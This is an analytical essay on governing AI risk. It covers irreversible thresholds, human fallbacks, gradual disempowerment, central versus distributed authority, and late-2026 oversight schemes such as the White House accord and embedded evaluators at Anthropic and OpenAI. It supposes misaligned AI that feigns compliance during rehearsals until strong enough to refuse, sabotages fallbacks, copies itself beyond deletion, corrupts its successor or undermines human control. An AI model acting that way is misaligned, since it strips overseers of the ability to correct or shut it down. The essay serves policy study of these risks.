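People usually learn to manage a dangerous technology by letting it fail and then fixing it. In 1954, two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in mid-air. Investigators put the fuselage of another Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly pressurized it until the metal cracked. They concluded that many flights had weakened the aircraft, and engineers used the lesson to make later jets safer. Sienicki and Sienicki see similar progress in nuclear energy, medicine and finance, and accept that this record is a good reason to be cautious about predicting catastrophe.

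Learning from failure works only if people can still act afterwards. After the Comet airliner crashes, engineers could study the wreckage and officials could ground the fleet. If people lost control of their civilisation, they might work out exactly what had gone wrong and still be unable to correct it.

People can still learn from smaller AI failures. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects many of them because accidents are probably inevitable when companies add unpredictable AI agents to systems that are already complex and tightly connected. He thinks failures that do little damage could be a good sign that people are learning, but warns that the damage could eventually be more than a company or a country can bear.

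Learning also takes time. If regulators needed 18 months to study a new ability and write a rule for it, and companies deployed an important new ability every six months, the rules would always be about three abilities behind. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that this delay isn't always dangerous, since older restrictions may already cover the new behaviour and companies can hold a system back until the safeguards are ready.

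### Rules to test and thresholds to avoid

The American judge Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that a single state could try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Countries could test many AI rules in the same way. One country could require newspapers to label articles written by AI, and another could make hospitals pay for their AI systems' mistakes. If a rule worked badly, legislators could repeal it and other countries could avoid it.

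Some steps would put everyone at risk, wherever someone took them. Examples might include releasing an AI that copies itself faster than people can delete it, letting AI systems train their own successors without human review, or giving one system command of an army that could defeat all the others. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 companies or countries each take such a step, and that each step has an independent 3% chance of permanently ending human control. The chance that at least one does so is

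1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%.

Countries can learn from trying different labelling laws. They can't safely set thresholds for the risk of losing control of AI this way, because successes in some countries couldn't make up for a permanent loss of control in another, which would also affect countries that had refused to take the risk. Governments would therefore need to agree on these thresholds in advance and gather their evidence from safer experiments, even though a weak system in a sealed laboratory may be a poor guide to how a strong one would behave outside it.

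Nobody knows exactly where these thresholds are, and a gradual loss of influence may not have one. A country could hand its tax collection to AI, then its power grid, then its courts. Each step might be reversible at the time, but by the last one there might be no officials left who could reverse the first. Legislators would have to keep track of everything they had delegated, as well as judge each decision separately.

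### Keeping a way back

The most direct protection against gradual loss of control is to delegate work to AI only in ways that people can undo. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend keeping human expertise, independent infrastructure, workable alternatives and the right to challenge decisions. For example, a city could let an AI run its water system but keep a trained crew and the right to end the contract at a month's notice.

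The city would also need to practise running the system without the AI, perhaps for one weekend a year. The crew might discover that their manuals were out of date or that the only engineer who understood the pumps had retired. But a rehearsal can't show whether a misaligned AI would let people take over when it mattered, because such an AI could step aside every year until it was strong enough to refuse. Managers might also make the exercise too easy, or cut the crew to save money.

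Human-run fallbacks for essential services would help against a takeover too, because people could shut down an AI without shutting down the hospitals. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Crews drove to the substations and restored the power by hand within hours. They couldn't have done this if the grid had lost its manual switches or the company had dismissed its crews. The officials and analysts in Smith and colleagues' crisis exercises listed stronger infrastructure as one of three main priorities for preparation, along with rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks and a detailed response plan.

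A fallback may depend on the AI system it is supposed to replace. A backup control room is little use if its staff need the AI to unlock the doors or order spare parts. An intelligent opponent would look for such dependencies and could sabotage the fallback before people needed it.

Crews and spare equipment also cost money, which is a disadvantage in a race. Jackson replies that countries compete on what they have left after paying for AI accidents. Suppose one country gains 10 a year from AI but loses 4 to accidents. A more careful country starts two years later, gains 9 a year and loses only 1. Eight years after the first country starts, both have a net gain of 48, and the careful country leads from then on.

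This gives even selfish governments a reason to pay for protection. But the careful country has to survive the first eight years, and its rival might use a two-year lead to dominate it. The argument also works best for damage that appears in the accounts every year. A slow loss of influence might seem harmless until people tried to reverse it.

### Spreading power and keeping track of it

Having several independent centres of power mainly guards against dictatorship, since anyone who seized one would still face the others. It can also help against a misaligned AI, but only if the centres don't all rely on the same system. If three governments bought their military AI from one developer, a single hidden instruction could turn all three armies against them.

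In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check it for secret loyalties, and give several independent groups access to their best systems. They also recommend that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and stop any one official from directing too much of it. But somebody has to enforce these rules against very powerful people. A president might dismiss the inspectors, and an AI that refused only unlawful orders would offer little protection once a loyal parliament had changed the law.

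None of this would reveal a gradual loss of influence, so Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring it. Statisticians could record AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital. They could also estimate what share of major company decisions AI makes, how much popular culture comes from people, and how hard the law has become for people to understand. If AI's share of major company decisions rose from 10% to 60% in five years, voters would have a warning while they could still respond.

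Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody knows where the tipping points are, or how to distinguish useful assistance from a loss of influence. A company could also improve its figures on human involvement by having a manager sign whatever the AI decided. Measurement alone wouldn't solve the problem, and Kulveit and colleagues would also tax AI revenue to subsidise human participation and limit what AI can own or decide, though they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps.

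They also warn that solving a problem in one institution can move it to another. People who lived on state payments, for instance, would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. They think nobody yet has a convincing picture of a society that uses highly capable AI and leaves people with meaningful influence. This makes gradual disempowerment harder to plan against than a takeover or a coup, where it is at least clear what to prevent.

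### Planning to recover

Some plans assume that prevention will partly fail. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should focus on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course its development takes, rather than race to build it first or try to slow it down. They propose making the AI industry harder to disrupt, preparing defences against rivals' AI-enabled forces, and leaving future leaders with as many options as possible.

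This strategy has the advantage of not depending on a prediction of who will build AGI first, but it is mainly meant to reduce the danger of conflict between states. A government could still come through the transition safely and then use its own AI to rule forever, or slowly stop needing its citizens.

Sienicki and Sienicki explain why the chance of recovery can be a misleading measure of safety. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, and people would recover in 80% of cases. The risk of a permanent loss through catastrophe is then 2%. Now suppose better security prevents most of the milder catastrophes. The chance of a catastrophe falls to 3%, but people would recover from only half of those that remain. The chance of recovery has dropped from 80% to 50%, yet the risk of a permanent loss has fallen to 1.5%. Neither risk figure includes a gradual loss without a catastrophe.

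### One strong authority or many rivals?

A powerful central authority might be able to find and stop a rogue AI anywhere in the world. It might also become a tyranny that nobody could remove. Many separate powers would make a permanent tyranny less likely, but they might race to build dangerous AI.

The best-known argument for central authority is in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In one of his examples, anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to do this, a world of eight billion would contain 8,000 such people, and police who stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight.

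Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably prevent every dangerous act or cooperate on every global problem, and at least a few people are willing to cause great destruction. Two ways out are extremely effective policing and strong global government. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" whose cameras and microphones let AI and human officers watch for forbidden activity. He doesn't claim the world should build such a system now, and he accepts that it could help a tyrant.

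Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" counts the death of 15% of the world's population as devastation, a horrific disaster but one from which humanity could recover. A worldwide surveillance state that became tyrannical might never end. Accepting such a state to prevent devastation could therefore be a bad trade. The case for central authority is stronger if the danger is an AI takeover, because that might be permanent too.

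Hanson argued in 2018 that a world government could make a suicidal decision for everyone, whereas a divided world can survive one government's madness. Caplan's fear that such a government would become totalitarian is another objection to the plan. David Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) suggests that civilisation may become fragile simply because its systems grow so complex, which watching individuals would do little to prevent. Worldwide surveillance would also rely on AI, so a misaligned system or small group that captured it would already have much of what it needed to rule the world.

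An example with invented numbers shows what has to be weighed. Suppose that a divided world has a 20% chance of a permanent AI takeover this century, and that a central authority would reduce this to 5%. If a permanent tyranny would be equally bad, the authority would be worth having only if its chance of becoming one was below about 16%, since

1 − 0.95 × 0.84 ≈ 20%.

Nobody can estimate either risk well enough to settle the question this way.

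Rivals could instead try to police each other. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage any AI project that might achieve it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks this would be dangerously unstable. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other country without nuclear weapons, and it would be hard to know when a rival was close enough to dominance to justify an attack. He proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, monitor each other's progress, and become resilient enough not to fear a sudden defeat. But his plan assumes that AI's power will grow gradually and unevenly. If one country suddenly gained an enormous lead, a promise would do little to protect the others.

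A better compromise might be an international authority with narrow powers. Its inspectors could check that nobody had crossed an agreed threshold, but it would have no army or advanced AI of its own, and countries would remain free to differ on everything else. The International Atomic Energy Agency works roughly like this, and North Korea exposed the weakness of the idea when it expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Other countries had nearly four years' warning and didn't stop it, and with AI they might have much less time.

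### What exists in December 2026

No international body has such powers over AI. The main American arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and not legally binding, though Trump called it morally binding.

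The companies have since agreed on the dates listed in Stan's (2026) *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies have set no date for the auditors to finish their work. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they will only "aim" to have the board committees meet by the end of January.

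Anthropic and OpenAI have also let outside assessors work inside the company, and Anthropic has an unusual voting structure.

| Arrangement | What it could detect | What it could block | What it could miss or fail to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal teams and controls | Models that break into other systems; controls that don't work | A dangerous release or training run, if managers agree | Misconduct by the managers |
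| Outside auditors | Controls that exist only on paper | Nothing directly | Problems that arise after the audit |
| Board committees | Problems that managers haven't fixed | A company's plans, if the board backs the committee | Anything the teams and auditors don't report |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks during training and internal use | Nothing directly | A company that ignores its warnings |
| Assessors at OpenAI | Models undermining human control; weak internal tests | Nothing directly | Problems outside the agreed scope |
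| Anthropic's voting structure | Nothing | Shareholders' attempts to force a risky release | Bad decisions by the founders or trustees |

The accord's four layers are less independent than they look, because each company employs the team, hires the auditor and supplies much of the information that reaches the board. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that extra checks add little if they share data or mistaken assumptions. A gap in a company's records could mislead all four layers.

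Assessors who work inside a company can check its work firsthand. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model that only the company's staff are using might also try to corrupt its successor.

*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that the company had started giving a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of employees. The team has six members, and Anthropic can't veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can remove confidential information from them. METR states its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026),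 but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose and describe the redactions, so readers know roughly what is missing but can't check the conclusions themselves. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, a reasonable concern that shows how openness can conflict with efforts to slow a race.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine human control and whether anyone could detect their reasoning about it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Apollo can publicly explain the limits on its work. According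 to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Nightingale researchers said those limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the scheme but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic socially to be one, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority. Gyges is right that METR can't block anything, but it could still discover a danger and warn the public, which would be valuable if a government or Anthropic's board was willing to act.

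Anthropic's voting structure could let a few people act even if most investors objected. According to Fortune's October 2026 article on the company's dual-class shares, a trust whose members may not directly hold Anthropic stock elects most of the board. A single share held through a company belonging to the seven founders carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. This arrangement could let Anthropic hold back a profitable but dangerous model, but it would also make it very hard for investors to overrule the founders if they made a reckless decision. The founders' control ends if their holding company has fewer than three of them for 90 days, while the trust's power has no end date but can be changed.

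None of these arrangements measures whether people in general are losing influence, and the accord doesn't cover Chinese developers. The accord also offers little protection against its own signatories. If a president and the companies with the best AI worked together to stay in power, the auditors would be reporting to the same people who were doing this.
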